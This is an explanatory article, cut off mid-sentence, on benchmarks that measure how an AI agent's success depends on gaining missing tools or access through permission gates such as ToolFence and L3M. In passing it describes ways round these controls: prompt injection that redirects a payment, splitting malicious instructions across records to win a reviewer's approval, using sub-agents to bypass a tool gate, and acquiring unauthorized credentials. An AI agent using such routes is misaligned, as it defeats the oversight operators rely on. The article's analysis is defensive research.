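# Capability-gap benchmarks: measuring how far a gated agent's success depends on acquiring what it lacks

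## Agents that must ask for the capabilities they lack

A capability-gap benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI agent cannot complete with its initial tools and access, but can complete once it gains one particular thing it lacks. The agent may have to find, build or ask for that thing. In many systems it must also pass a gate, a check outside the model that allows or refuses an action or a new capability before it takes effect. These benchmarks measure how much an agent's usefulness depends on gaining what it lacks, and how much the gate reduces that usefulness.

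For example, a company might ask an agent to compare its record of payments to a supplier with the supplier's own record, and to list every entry that appears in only one of them. The agent has permission to read the folder with the company's ledger but not the one with the supplier's, and better arithmetic can't make up for the missing file. The agent can get the file by a route the operator allows, report that it could not do the job, or hand in something that only looks like a reconciliation.

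Products commonly restrict agents in this way. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes a version of Claude Desktop in which users attach folders to a session. The agent can read, create and change files anywhere inside those folders, and administrators can limit which folders users may attach. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork*, users also choose which folders and tools the agent can use there, and the agent needs approval to delete anything.

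### The model and the harness around it

A language model by itself only produces text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on such a model that selects and executes actions through a harness, the layer of software between the model and its environment. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, a call might name a file reader and give the path of a ledger. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model answers without calling a tool or the run hits a limit.

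Some tools start other agents, called sub-agents. *RocketSmith* (2026) describes a sub-agent as a child instance with its own system prompt, subset of tools and context window (the text a model can take in at once). The parent gets back only a summary of the sub-agent's final response. For an agent that lacks a tool, a sub-agent that has it may be nearly as good, so the agent can bypass a gate that covers tools but not sub-agents.

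The gate is part of the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists control mechanisms as one of the four parts any harness must have, along with the loop, the tool interface and context management. Gertler and colleagues divide the controls into a sandbox, which sets the technical boundary around files, network and processes, and a permission model, which determines which actions inside that boundary are automatic, which need approval and which are forbidden. The two can fail independently. An agent whose permissions are too loose can wreck files inside an intact sandbox, and no approval rule can hold a process that has escaped the sandbox. If the sandbox leaves out the supplier's folder, the file may not appear to exist to the ledger agent, whereas a permission rule gives the agent a refusal it can respond to.

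An agent's success rate depends on both the model and the harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 coding tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor's harness. The test did not match the two runs for computing effort, but a gap of that size is reason enough to hold the harness fixed when studying the gate.

### Why an operator starts an agent with little

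Agents are made to ask for capabilities because of least privilege, an old rule of computer security. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) states it as giving an entity the minimum privilege it needs for its function. An ordinary app gets only its own part of the filesystem, but an agent typically gets uniform access to every tool call, whether or not the task needs it. This is partly because a language model can carry out many different functions, so nobody can write down the minimum in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers are tempted to grant broad tools and credentials at the start, because an agent's value lies in its flexibility and this is the easy way to get it. The paper applies least privilege at several levels, from the list of tools the agent sees down to the arguments of a single call and the authority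 a sub-agent inherits.

Much of this literature concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. But agents with broad permissions also use them needlessly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a result from 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have sufficed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) aims to reduce this by instructing agents to retry at the same privilege level before escalating and by training them to treat escalation as a last resort. An operator who withholds the powerful tool does not have to rely on the agent's restraint, but some tasks then require a capability the agent lacks.

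### Capability and authority

A capability is anything an agent can use to act: a tool, access to a file or other resource, or a sub-agent it can start. Authority is what the agent is allowed to do, as distinct from what its tools could do. Security engineers, however, often use "capability" for a token that carries permission. The word has that meaning in ToolFence and L3M, two systems described below, where "permission" or "token" is a safer term.

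An agent can gain capability without gaining authority. If the ledger agent writes a script that matches entries by date and amount, it can do in one call what used to take fifty, but the script can read only the files that the agent could already read. An agent can also gain authority while its set of tools stays the same. For example, it might call a cloud service's "create server" tool, which it was already allowed to use, and get back a server with a login that opens other systems. Access to the supplier's folder would give the agent both capability and authority, because its file reader already works and only permission is missing.

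*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines how an agent can acquire resources it was not authorized to have through a tool that has not changed. In the main example, a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment, amount, order and delivery receipt all check out, but the agent receives an administrator credential with access to the outside network. A spending limit does not prevent violations that cost nothing, such as enrolling four free workers under four aliases when the policy allows one. A refund does not help either if the credential keeps working.

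Their remedy requires six steps before an agent can use a new resource: propose, reserve, dispatch, quarantine, resolve, activate. After the agent proposes the acquisition, the system reserves the budget it will need and sends the order. The result goes into a vault that the agent cannot open. A resolver then uses the provider's authenticated records to determine what the new resource can do. Activation requires a new decision that considers the resource together with everything else active under the same controller, so that several harmless-looking acquisitions cannot add up to a forbidden one. If activation is approved, the agent gets a handle for using the resource, but never the raw credential. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays locked. Cloud providers already do some of this piecemeal. Amazon's AWS, for instance, separates permission to launch a machine from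 permission to attach a particular role to it.

In a staged test of 18 cases that ran from a tool call to the start of a software container, both legitimate paths completed and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorized start request. Zhu and Wang fixed those cases in advance, so the result is evidence that the mechanism works as designed. It doesn't show how often working agents run into the problem, or how much legitimate work such a gate would stop. The safety proofs also assume that every acquisition passes through the system's broker. Zhu and Wang exclude ordinary tool installation unless it creates something like an external account, a credential or a new agent, so the ledger agent's matching script needs some other gate.

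### Finding, writing and being granted

Acquisition means gaining a capability during a task. The ledger agent could do this by finding an existing tool, such as an export function in the accounting system that returns the supplier's entries, by writing a tool, or by asking for access to the folder and being granted it. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that a tool discovered at run time must first pass a privileged admission step that ties it to a scope and to audit rules, and that a system should treat all model output as a proposal rather than a command.

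The route that can work depends on what the agent lacks. An agent can't open a closed folder by writing its own script. But if the supplier's ledger were readable and only too long for the agent's context window, a script would solve the problem without anyone granting anything. The same gate can therefore let an agent close one kind of gap easily and prevent it from closing another, as the next two designs show.

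### ToolFence, where a refusal can lead to a grant

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) defends against prompt injection by filtering individual tool calls. At step t the model proposes a set of calls Cₜ, and a controller outside the model lets only a subset Eₜ ⊆ Cₜ reach the tools. The controller relies on a list of permissions that a separate language model writes before the task begins, using only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, so it sees nothing an attacker could have altered. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it has, where the sensitive arguments must come from and how many times the agent may use it. For a request to pay $100 to BillPay, the permission covers one call to the payment tool with that recipient and amount. If a planted instruction then leads the agent to try sending the same sum to Mallory, the controller blocks the call because the recipient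 doesn't match. It makes this comparison with a fixed rule rather than a model.

A list written in advance will sometimes leave out a step the task turns out to need. In one of Li and colleagues' examples the user asks the agent to answer an email with a named file from a cloud drive, and the plan may omit the search of the drive. ToolFence has a channel for such cases:

1. The agent proposes the search. No permission covers it, so the monitor denies the call.
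2. The controller records the denied call as a pending proposal, with its exact arguments, the task and the current stage of the work. The agent's permissions do not change.
3. A reviewer, in the experiments an isolated language model, approves or vetoes the proposal.
4. After an approval, the controller issues a contract for this task only, with the exact arguments and a limited number of uses.
5. The agent must propose the search again. The controller checks the new call against the contract and the current state of the task, reserves one use and lets the call run. A confirmed success spends the use, and a confirmed non-execution gives it back.

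The last step matters when measuring the gate, because approval doesn't run the blocked action and the agent must try it again. An agent that treats the first refusal as final will fail the task even though the reviewer has approved the access it needs, and that failure reflects the agent's lack of persistence as much as the gate's strictness.

The reviewer can wrongly approve or wrongly refuse a request. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a malicious action look like a necessary step, and so may get overly broad approval. Refusing something the policy should have allowed is a false denial, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting false denials alongside the attacks a system prevents.

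### L3M, where new tools add no authority

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, take the opposite position on what an agent may gain by its own efforts. Their harness is written in Lean 4, a programming language whose type checker also verifies mathematical proofs. Each agent has a grant, a record of what a human or a parent agent allows it to do. When the agent starts, the harness turns the grant into tokens, for example one for the directories it may access and one for the network hosts it may connect to. Every operation on files, processes or the network takes a token as an argument. The model is offered only the tools that its tokens cover, so there is no denied call to turn into a proposal.

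The agent can write new tools. Suppose it has to collect the TODO notes in a large body of code. Going through the files one by one takes model calls for each file and fills up the context window. The agent can instead write the scan once, as a small "sealed" program saved in its own directory. At the agent's next start, the harness determines whether to offer that program as a tool. The source must be a single self-contained term, with no unsafe code and no way to construct a token. The program's type must declare which of eleven kinds of effect it uses, so a program that fetches a web page without declaring network access does not compile. The agent's existing tokens must also cover everything the program declares.

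When the program runs, it receives only those tokens. It cannot open a shell or call the model. It can start sub-agents, but only through the harness's usual check, which rejects any child whose requested grant goes beyond the parent's. Eisenach and colleagues summarize the result as "Capability grows; authority does not", and Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, builds a runtime on much the same principle. The proof about admitted programs is narrower than that summary, since it covers only the components a program names directly. The designers argue that a malicious program has no other way out and test this claim, but they have not proved it.

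An L3M agent could thus write an excellent program for matching ledger entries and still lack access to the supplier's folder. For that, it would need a new grant from the human or from an agent above it. In ToolFence, the same agent could get access by submitting a proposal, if its file tool is technically able to open the folder and the reviewer agrees.

Neither design establishes how useful an agent remains behind its gate. A study would need to measure how much of the agent's success comes from acquiring capabilities and how much success the gate takes away. To measure both, it would run the same agent on the same tasks under four conditions: no acquisition, acquisition through the gate, acquisition without the gate, and the missing capability supplied at the start. It would also need a check of the results that the agent's own system neither runs nor can change. No published study appears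 to combine a task that can't be done without a withheld capability, a gate on acquiring that capability, and such an outside check, so the evidence has to come from studies that have one or two of the three.

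## The comparison and the quantities it yields

The literature has no settled names for the four conditions, so "fixed", "gated", "open" and "supplied" are labels coined for this comparison. In the fixed condition, the agent has only what it starts with. In the gated condition, it can try to gain what it lacks, but only through the gate. In the open condition, there is no gate, but the agent must still notice that something is missing and then find it, build it or ask for it. In the supplied condition, it has the missing capability from the first turn.

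In the fixed arm, the ledger agent can never open the supplier's folder. In the gated arm, it can request access but may be refused. In the open arm, requests for access always succeed. In the supplied arm, the folder is already attached when the agent starts work.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 capability-gap tasks, once in each arm, with these invented results:

| Arm | How the agent can get the missing capability | Tasks solved |
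|---|---|---|
| Fixed | It cannot | 4 |
| Gated | By any route the gate allows | 58 |
| Open | By any route it finds | 70 |
| Supplied | It has it from the start | 82 |

Three subtractions give the quantities of interest:

- acquisition dependence = gated − fixed = 58 − 4 = 54 points
- governance cost = open − gated = 70 − 58 = 12 points
- acquisition loss = supplied − open = 82 − 70 = 12 points

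They add up to 78 points, the difference between the supplied and fixed arms. This is how much the capability raises this agent's score when the agent doesn't have to look for it. The agent fails the other 18 tasks even when given the capability.

Acquisition dependence describes the agent and the gate together. With the same agent and tasks, a gate that refused every request would reduce the gated arm to about 4 tasks and dependence to about zero, and raise the governance cost to 66 points. The value of acquisition to the agent alone is the open arm's score minus the fixed arm's, or 66 points. The gate in the example preserves 54 of those points, about 82%.

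Acquisition loss is what the agent loses by having to find or build the capability itself. The closest published design for measuring it is *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tests skills, folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can load when a task calls for them. Each agent is to run with no skill, with a skill that a person has chosen for the task, and with a library from which the agent must choose. The difference between the last two conditions corresponds to acquisition loss. Dong and colleagues have so far published the design and four tasks, but no results.

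*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar difference on 84 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35.4% of them without skills and 51.2% with hand-picked skills in its environment. When it had to search for those skills among 34,000 others, it solved 40.1%. Having to search therefore removed 11.1 of the 15.8 percentage points that the skills had added. Kimi K2.5's success rate fell by 5.4 points when it had to search.

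Building a capability can leave an agent worse off than doing without it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that expert-written skills raised the success of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by 18.2 points, while skills the agent wrote for itself lowered it by 8.1. Their audit of the runs found that the agent sometimes failed to discover its skills when solving the task, put effort into writing skills instead of solving, or wrote confident but wrong instructions. An open arm can thus score below a fixed arm, although on true capability-gap tasks the fixed arm scores so low that the open arm has little room to fall below it.

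### What must stay the same between arms

The subtractions isolate the effects of acquisition and the gate only if everything else stays the same, including the model and the harness. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), the same skills produced gains of 4.6 to 19.5 points across nine combinations of model and harness. That 14.9-point spread is large enough to hide a 12-point loss from governance.

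Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists what an evaluator should pin: the model version, decoding settings, exact prompts, the state of the task's files, tool definitions and permissions, the harness version and the grader version. In a gate experiment, only the permissions for the missing capability vary. Jarmak had to discard one of her own designs because only one arm altered the code repository before the agent saw it, so tasks with the same name differed between arms.

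Prompts need care because a helpful sentence can give away part of the task. If the gated prompt mentions that the agent may request the supplier's folder, the agent no longer has to work out that the folder is what it lacks. Dong and colleagues use the same prompt in all their conditions and never name a skill in it. In half of their runs, which supply the headline results, they start the agent in a new session with no memory of earlier runs. In the other half, which they report separately, the agent may draw on memory of past successes. A gate experiment needs sessions without memory, because an agent in the gated arm might otherwise find a script that it wrote in the open arm, and the gate's effect would look smaller than it is.

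Limits on turns, tokens and time should be equal too, even though the gated agent uses some of its allowance on requests. In ToolFence, for example, a step that needs approval takes at least two calls. If the extra call makes the agent run out of turns, the failed task is a real effect of the gate. Time spent waiting for a human reviewer is harder to account for. The simplest solution is to stop the agent's clock during the wait and report the delay separately, so that a slow reviewer doesn't make the agent look incapable.

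Benchmarks usually repeat runs that break for reasons outside the agent's control. Dong and colleagues, for example, repeat a run after an API timeout or a network fault. A gate experiment needs an exception, because an approval service that times out is part of the gate, and repeating the run would erase some of the gate's effect, which the experiment is supposed to measure.

The same grader must judge every arm without knowing which arm a result came from. It will still make errors, and if these errors are more common in one arm than another, they distort the differences between arms as well as the scores.

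### Testing the difference task by task

Because the arms attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them one task at a time. In the invented example, the gated and open arms divide the 100 tasks like this:

| | Open arm solves | Open arm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gated arm solves | 54 | 4 |
| Gated arm fails | 16 | 26 |

The 80 tasks on which the arms agree do not affect the difference between them. The governance cost comes from the other 20 and equals (16 − 4)/100, or 12 percentage points. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same formula to compare two methods, calling the tasks that only the new method gets right "fixes" and those that only the old method gets right "breaks".

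McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a split. If the gate made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either arm, so the 20 disagreements would behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 4 or fewer heads is

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0059.

The terms are the numbers of ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads. An equally uneven split in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles the probability, giving p ≈ 0.012. If the gate had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one experiment in 85.

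This is the exact form of the test. A common chi-squared approximation would give a p-value of 0.007 here. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the convention of using the exact form when fewer than 25 pairs disagree. The choice can also matter in larger samples. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) describes two models on a public leaderboard whose difference has a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test, so only the approximation puts it below the usual 0.05 threshold.

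An evaluator who kept only the totals, 70 and 58, would have to treat them as results from unrelated sets of tasks. A standard two-proportion test then gives p ≈ 0.08, which most readers would consider inconclusive. A paired test is more sensitive because much of the variation in scores comes from some tasks being harder than others, and comparing both arms on the same task removes that variation. Across 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

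A small p-value doesn't show how large the governance cost is. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports each exact McNemar test with a Newcombe interval, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between paired proportions. In the example, this interval runs from about 3 to 20 points, which is good evidence that the governance cost is above zero but gives only a rough idea of its size. The paper also applies Holm's adjustment, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. If the evaluator tests all three differences between the arms, the adjusted p-value for the governance cost is at most 0.024.

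Kotawala also gives a formula for the number of tasks an experiment needs:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected and σ² is the variance of the task-by-task differences. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In the example, each task contributes +1, −1 or 0, so σ² = 0.20 − 0.12² ≈ 0.186. Detecting a 12-point drop in success requires about 101 tasks, so the experiment is barely large enough. Detecting a 3-point drop would require about 1,700 tasks if the arms still disagreed on a fifth of them. A benchmark of 100 tasks can therefore detect a gate that greatly reduces success, but a result of "no significant difference" would be poor evidence that the gate has little effect.

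The analysis so far treats one run as the agent's result on a task, although the same agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 agent runs in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and she recommends at least three runs per configuration. With repeated runs, the evaluator can average the results on each task and then use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks from the original set. Dong and colleagues plan 10,000 such draws, using the same tasks for every condition in each draw. Entering three runs on each of 100 tasks into McNemar's test as 300 separate tasks would be wrong, because runs on the same task are far from independent.

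Some of the 4 tasks that only the gated arm passed may be luck of this kind, but a gate can also turn a failure into a pass. In a test case from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), an agent had to create a calendar event for lunch, and a message it received also contained a request to forward a private birthday invitation to an unrelated person. The agent proposed the same seven tool calls with and without the gate. The grader accepted only the expected event and its invitation email, so the ungated run failed and the gated run passed.

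### What the governance cost consists of

The figure of 12 points doesn't reveal whether the gate is badly designed. For that, an evaluator has to look through the logs of the 16 tasks that only the open arm solved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they divide as follows:

- **False denials (7 tasks).** For example, the ledger agent asked to read the supplier's folder, which the operator had approved for this work, and the reviewer vetoed the request.
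- **Correct refusals (3 tasks).** The open arm succeeded by a route the policy forbids, such as taking the supplier's ledger from a colleague's private mailbox. The gate closed that route, and the agent kept working but could not finish by a permitted one.
- **Stalls (4 tasks).** After a refusal, a permitted route was still available, but the agent gave up or kept repeating the refused call. This includes the ToolFence case where a reviewer approves the request and the agent never tries the action again.
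- **No refusal (2 tasks).** The gate refused nothing, so the loss is due to chance or to the turns the agent spent on requests.

Only false denials are gate errors. The operator installed the gate to produce correct refusals and did not want the open arm's success on those tasks. A stall is the agent's failure, because the agent had a permitted way to proceed, so loosening the policy is the wrong remedy. The gate's designer still has a reason to count stalls, since better refusal messages might prevent some of them.

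Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a false-deny rate for the same purpose, to separate losses caused by a gate's mistakes from those caused by its legitimate refusals. That rate counts actions, whereas governance cost counts tasks, and the two can differ widely. If a task needs ten gated actions and the gate wrongly refuses each with an independent probability of 2%, about 18% of tasks will have at least one false denial. How many of those tasks fail depends on whether the agent can recover.

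Sorting the lost tasks needs a fixed rule, because one run can contain a false denial, a correct refusal and an agent that gives up. The grader in *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) checks nine requirements in a set order and records the first one that a failed run did not meet, along with how the run ended. A gate experiment could similarly assign each lost task to the first refusal that blocked a route the agent needed and that no later approval reversed.

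It also needs a standard for what the policy should have allowed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests giving each task an explicit list of grants and separate rules for checking the effects of the agent's actions, so that any authorized plan can pass. The paper presents such benchmarks as an open challenge. Without a standard written in advance, people reading the logs would have to decide afterward which refusals were mistakes, and the gate's own designers would be tempted to undercount them.

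The 16 lost tasks are a gross count. Subtracting the 4 tasks that only the gated arm won leaves a net loss of 12. Correcting all seven false denials would win back at most those seven tasks, since the agent might still fail some of them.

A low governance cost does not by itself show that a gate is good. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a mechanism that allows everything scores perfectly on usefulness and provides no security. In the example, an agent under such a gate would solve about 70 tasks, and the governance cost would be zero. Success rates don't reveal the lack of security, because an agent with excessive access often doesn't use it in a normal run. The governance cost therefore has to appear next to a measure of what the gate stopped.

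Tallam raises a more basic objection to using an ungated agent as the standard. Regulated companies won't deploy one, so they don't actually lose the extra success it achieves in a test environment. Their realistic alternative to the gated arm is the fixed arm, so the relevant number is the 54-point dependence. This is a fair point about how to interpret the 12 points, but the open arm still shows the most success a better gate could recover, and the logs show which part of that the policy would permit. A company choosing only between two gates can skip the open arm, because the difference between their governance costs equals the difference between their gated scores.

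### Tasks where the agent never uses the capability

A task can appear to require a tool without measuring the tool's effect. Jarmak describes a candidate task for a benchmark of coding tools that had passed every check she could make without running it. In the trial run, the agent worked for 41 turns and never called the tool under test. Both arms had in effect received the same treatment, so she removed the task from the comparison. She advises treating each candidate task as a hypothesis and confirming in a pilot that it separates the arms.

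The supplied arm is the useful pilot for capability-gap tasks. If the agent finishes a task there without using the supplied capability, it has another way to do the work, and the task has no gap for that agent. The 4 tasks that the agent solved in the fixed arm are suspect for the same reason. The company's ledger may have contained enough notes to reconstruct the supplier's entries, or the agent may have guessed and the grader accepted the guess.

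Jarmak insists that the evaluator declare the exclusion rule before seeing which arm won, since otherwise the rule becomes a way to improve the result. In acquisition experiments, the rule should also remove whole tasks from every arm, based on the pilot, and not exclude individual runs from the main experiment. An agent that fails because it never thinks to ask for the supplier's folder has not used the capability either, but that failure is part of what the gated and open arms are meant to measure. Dropping such runs would overstate how well the agent acquires what it needs.

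An agent may not use a helpful capability even when it is directly available. Liu and colleagues found that Claude loaded all the hand-picked skills in only 49% of runs in which they were directly available, and in 31% when the environment also contained distracting ones. Instructing it to load them all raised its success rate from 51.2% to 55.4%. The supplied arm therefore doesn't necessarily show the best the agent can do with the capability. Its score and the acquisition loss both depend on whether the prompt tells the agent what it has been given. Evaluators can measure this effect by running the supplied arm with and without that information in the prompt, or at least report how often the agent used the capability.

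### From selected tasks to real work

The measure is limited mainly by how the tasks are chosen. A benchmark designer keeps tasks that the fixed arm fails and that become solvable once the agent has the missing capability. The fixed score is therefore close to zero by design, and a reasonably competent agent behind a reasonably permissive gate will show high acquisition dependence. The 54 points are good evidence of how this agent copes with a gap, but they don't measure how often gaps occur in real work.

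Other benchmarks have milder versions of the problem. In *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues report that expert-written skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%, but they had rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so selection accounts for part of the gain. Withholding tools can have a much smaller effect on an ordinary collection of tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) varied the tools available to coding agents and found that success rates differed by less than three points. The agents reached the same answers by other paths and at a different cost.

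To estimate the effect on real work, an operator has to reweight the results by how common each kind of task is. Jarmak gives the same advice for any test set that deliberately contains more rare cases than the deployed system will see. If a share q of real tasks has a capability gap, then

overall governance cost = q × (cost on gap tasks) + (1 − q) × (cost on ordinary tasks).

Suppose q is 10%. The gate's 12-point reduction in success on gap tasks then lowers overall success by 1.2 points, and the 54-point dependence becomes 5.4 points overall. If the gate also lowers success on ordinary tasks by 1 point, through needless refusals or wasted turns, that adds 0.9 points to the overall loss, for a total of 2.1. If it lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 1.3 points, those tasks would contribute as much to the overall loss as the gap tasks it was tested on.

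The same weighting applies among gap tasks. A benchmark might contain equal numbers of missing files, missing tools and missing sub-agents, while most of the gaps in an accounting department are folders the agent can't open. If the gate handles folder requests badly and other requests well, the benchmark's average will understate the harm to that department.

An operator can estimate q by drawing a random sample of past tasks and checking which ones required something the agent lacked. The loss on ordinary tasks is harder to estimate because it requires running the gated and open arms on ordinary work, where the gate rarely matters and the differences are small. If the arms disagree on 5% of those tasks, detecting a loss of 1 point takes about 3,900 tasks by Kotawala's formula, even though ordinary tasks make up nine tenths of the work in this example.

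## Building tasks that need the missing capability

Comparing the four arms means little unless each task meets both conditions of a capability gap: the agent fails without what the designer withheld and succeeds with it. The first condition ensures that the task requires the missing capability. The second rules out other causes of failure, such as a corrupt file, an ambiguous instruction or a wrong answer key.

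A capability is necessary for a task only if every plan that would succeed uses it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which includes deliberately unsolvable tasks, describes this kind of dependence as a missing precondition, meaning that no valid plan exists because the task needs something the agent lacks and can't recover from its context and tools. Test runs alone can't establish that a capability is necessary, since a cleverer agent might find a plan that the tested one missed. The designer needs to explain why the task's construction rules out other plans, and also needs runs in which capable agents try and fail.

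Deleting a tool creates a capability gap only if the remaining tools can't do the same job. In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) remove tools without creating a gap. Their 1,588 tasks run in six successive versions of a large tool collection, in which tools disappear, split or merge. They reject any new version unless its tools still cover every original function. The strongest system they tested solved only 42.3% of tasks, so an agent can fail often even when nothing it needs is missing.

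In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the tools that tasks need. They had three models solve tasks from four public benchmarks, noted which tools appeared in every successful run, and removed those. This made 1,036 of 2,327 tasks impossible in principle. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and judged 94.7% of them infeasible. In the others, a remaining tool could replace the missing one.

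Cheng and colleagues point out that the method works only with a closed list of tools, because an agent that can find new tools may get around the removal. In a capability-gap task, the method can therefore support a claim about the fixed arm. For the gated and open arms, the designer also has to ask which other acquisitions would solve the task, because an agent there may succeed without the capability under test.

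### ToolGate: testing every candidate both ways

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, test both conditions on each candidate before accepting it. They wanted multiple-choice questions that require FEniCSx, an open-source package for solving partial differential equations numerically. One example gives the equations for a deformed mesh and asks for an integral to six decimal places. They call their checks "gates", but these checks select questions and do not control an agent's permissions. The procedure has four steps:

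1. A model with access to the software writes a question, four options, a proposed answer and a script that computes it.
2. A verifier runs the script on a copy of the question without the proposed answer. The candidate survives if the script finishes and prints the same answer.
3. A model without any tools answers the question three times, with the options in a new random order each time. Two correct answers disqualify the candidate as too easy.
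4. An agent with the software starts in a fresh workspace, without the script or the answer, and has five minutes to solve the question. The candidate survives if it succeeds.

For the final selection, Zhang and colleagues repeated the third step with three models. Few candidates were left:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (candidates generated) | | 500 |
| Script failed or gave another answer | 22 | 478 |
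| GPT-5.4 solved it without the software | 127 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 solved it without the software | 95 | 256 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning at greater length, solved it without the software | 121 | 135 |
| Agent with the software failed | 5 | 130 |
| Exact duplicate | 2 | 128 |

Almost all the candidates had a working script, but 343 of those 478 did not need the software. GPT-5.5 alone solved nearly half of the tasks the other two models had left unsolved, so a newer model would probably remove more. The designer therefore has to repeat the check for each new agent.

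The third step is easy to get wrong, as Zhang and colleagues did when they first ran it with the answer options in a fixed order. The generator had put the right answer at C in 43.9% of the verified questions, and GPT-5.4 chose C in 66% of its calls. The check rejected 260 questions as too easy, but 191 of them no longer counted as easy once the order was random. Their figures also imply that 58 of the 218 questions it accepted were easy for the same model.

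Shuffling leaves other clues. In 80% of the verified questions, the right answer was one of the two middle values, so picking one of those two at random succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The threshold of two correct answers out of three is also lenient, since a question that a model gets right on half its calls passes half the time. Multiple choice makes checking simple, but an open answer with far more than four possible values is better for a capability-gap task.

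The fourth step can also let through questions whose expected answers are wrong. A later audit found that 97 of the 130 questions that passed this step mishandled the software's data layout in the same way. The agent with the software had returned the expected answer on all 97, presumably because it made the same mistake as the question's author. Success with the capability shows that an agent can produce the expected answer, but someone who knows the subject still has to check that the answer is right.

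Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes more than access to the software. The model without the software answered in a single call, while the agent with it could write code, read error messages and try again. Some of the measured gap may come from those extra attempts.

### Knowledge-gated tasks: withholding what no model could know

*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds gaps into its tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues find them by trial. Each task is paired with a short document, the "artefact", which contains private conventions, reference tables and sometimes utility code. The agent gets the same instruction, byte for byte, whether or not it gets the document. The instruction never mentions the document and refers only to "the established in-house specification".

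In one task, the agent must calculate the total cost of a product from its list of parts. Under the conventions in the document, overhead is 12% and compounds at every level of assembly, and a missing price counts as zero. An agent without the document can calculate a reasonable total, but the grader accepts only the total those conventions produce.

Tian and colleagues distinguish such conventions from "operators", which are algorithms that are hard to write from memory, such as a particular measure of how central a person is in a network. Only conventions make the document strictly necessary, because a good enough agent could reconstruct an operator but could not work out an arbitrary overhead rate.

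Before running anything, they check each task for leaks by searching the instruction and the data for the withheld values and any mention of the document. They have scripts that do this automatically for nine of their fifteen tasks. This kind of search finds exact values but can miss a hint phrased in other words.

They then ran each task five times in each of three conditions: Claude Opus 4.8 with the document, Opus without it, and Qwen3.6-Plus, in a different harness, with it. They kept a task if Opus passed at least three runs with the document and none without it, and Qwen passed at most two. Seven of the fifteen tasks met these criteria. Across all fifteen, Opus passed 51 of 75 runs with the document and 0 of 75 without it, while Qwen passed 17 of 75 with it.

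A capability-gap benchmark doesn't need the limit on Qwen's successes, which removes tasks that are already easy for the second agent. Without that limit, ten of the fifteen tasks would have qualified. The other five show why the second condition matters. On three of them, Opus failed all five runs even with the document, so its failures without the document aren't evidence that the document was what it lacked.

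Tian and colleagues also replaced the document for the parts-cost task with one of nearly the same length and structure but with three wrong conventions. Opus went from five passes in five runs to none, which shows that the agent needs the right content, not just an extra file to read. This control is easy to add to any capability-gap task, but they tried it on only one.

In another test, Qwen failed all five runs on each of two tasks even though it had the document. When the researchers pasted the document and the data into an ordinary conversation, Qwen applied the conventions correctly in all 20 attempts. Its failures in the full harness therefore probably came from trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output. An agent that fails in the supplied arm may be failing for similar reasons, in which case it would be a mistake to discard the task as too hard.

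This design instructs agents to apply common conventions if they find no specification, so that they submit an answer either way. A task that requires the agent to notice what it lacks and ask for it must leave out that instruction.

### How little a few failures prove

Five failures in a row look like strong evidence that an agent can't do a task. They aren't. If the agent's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

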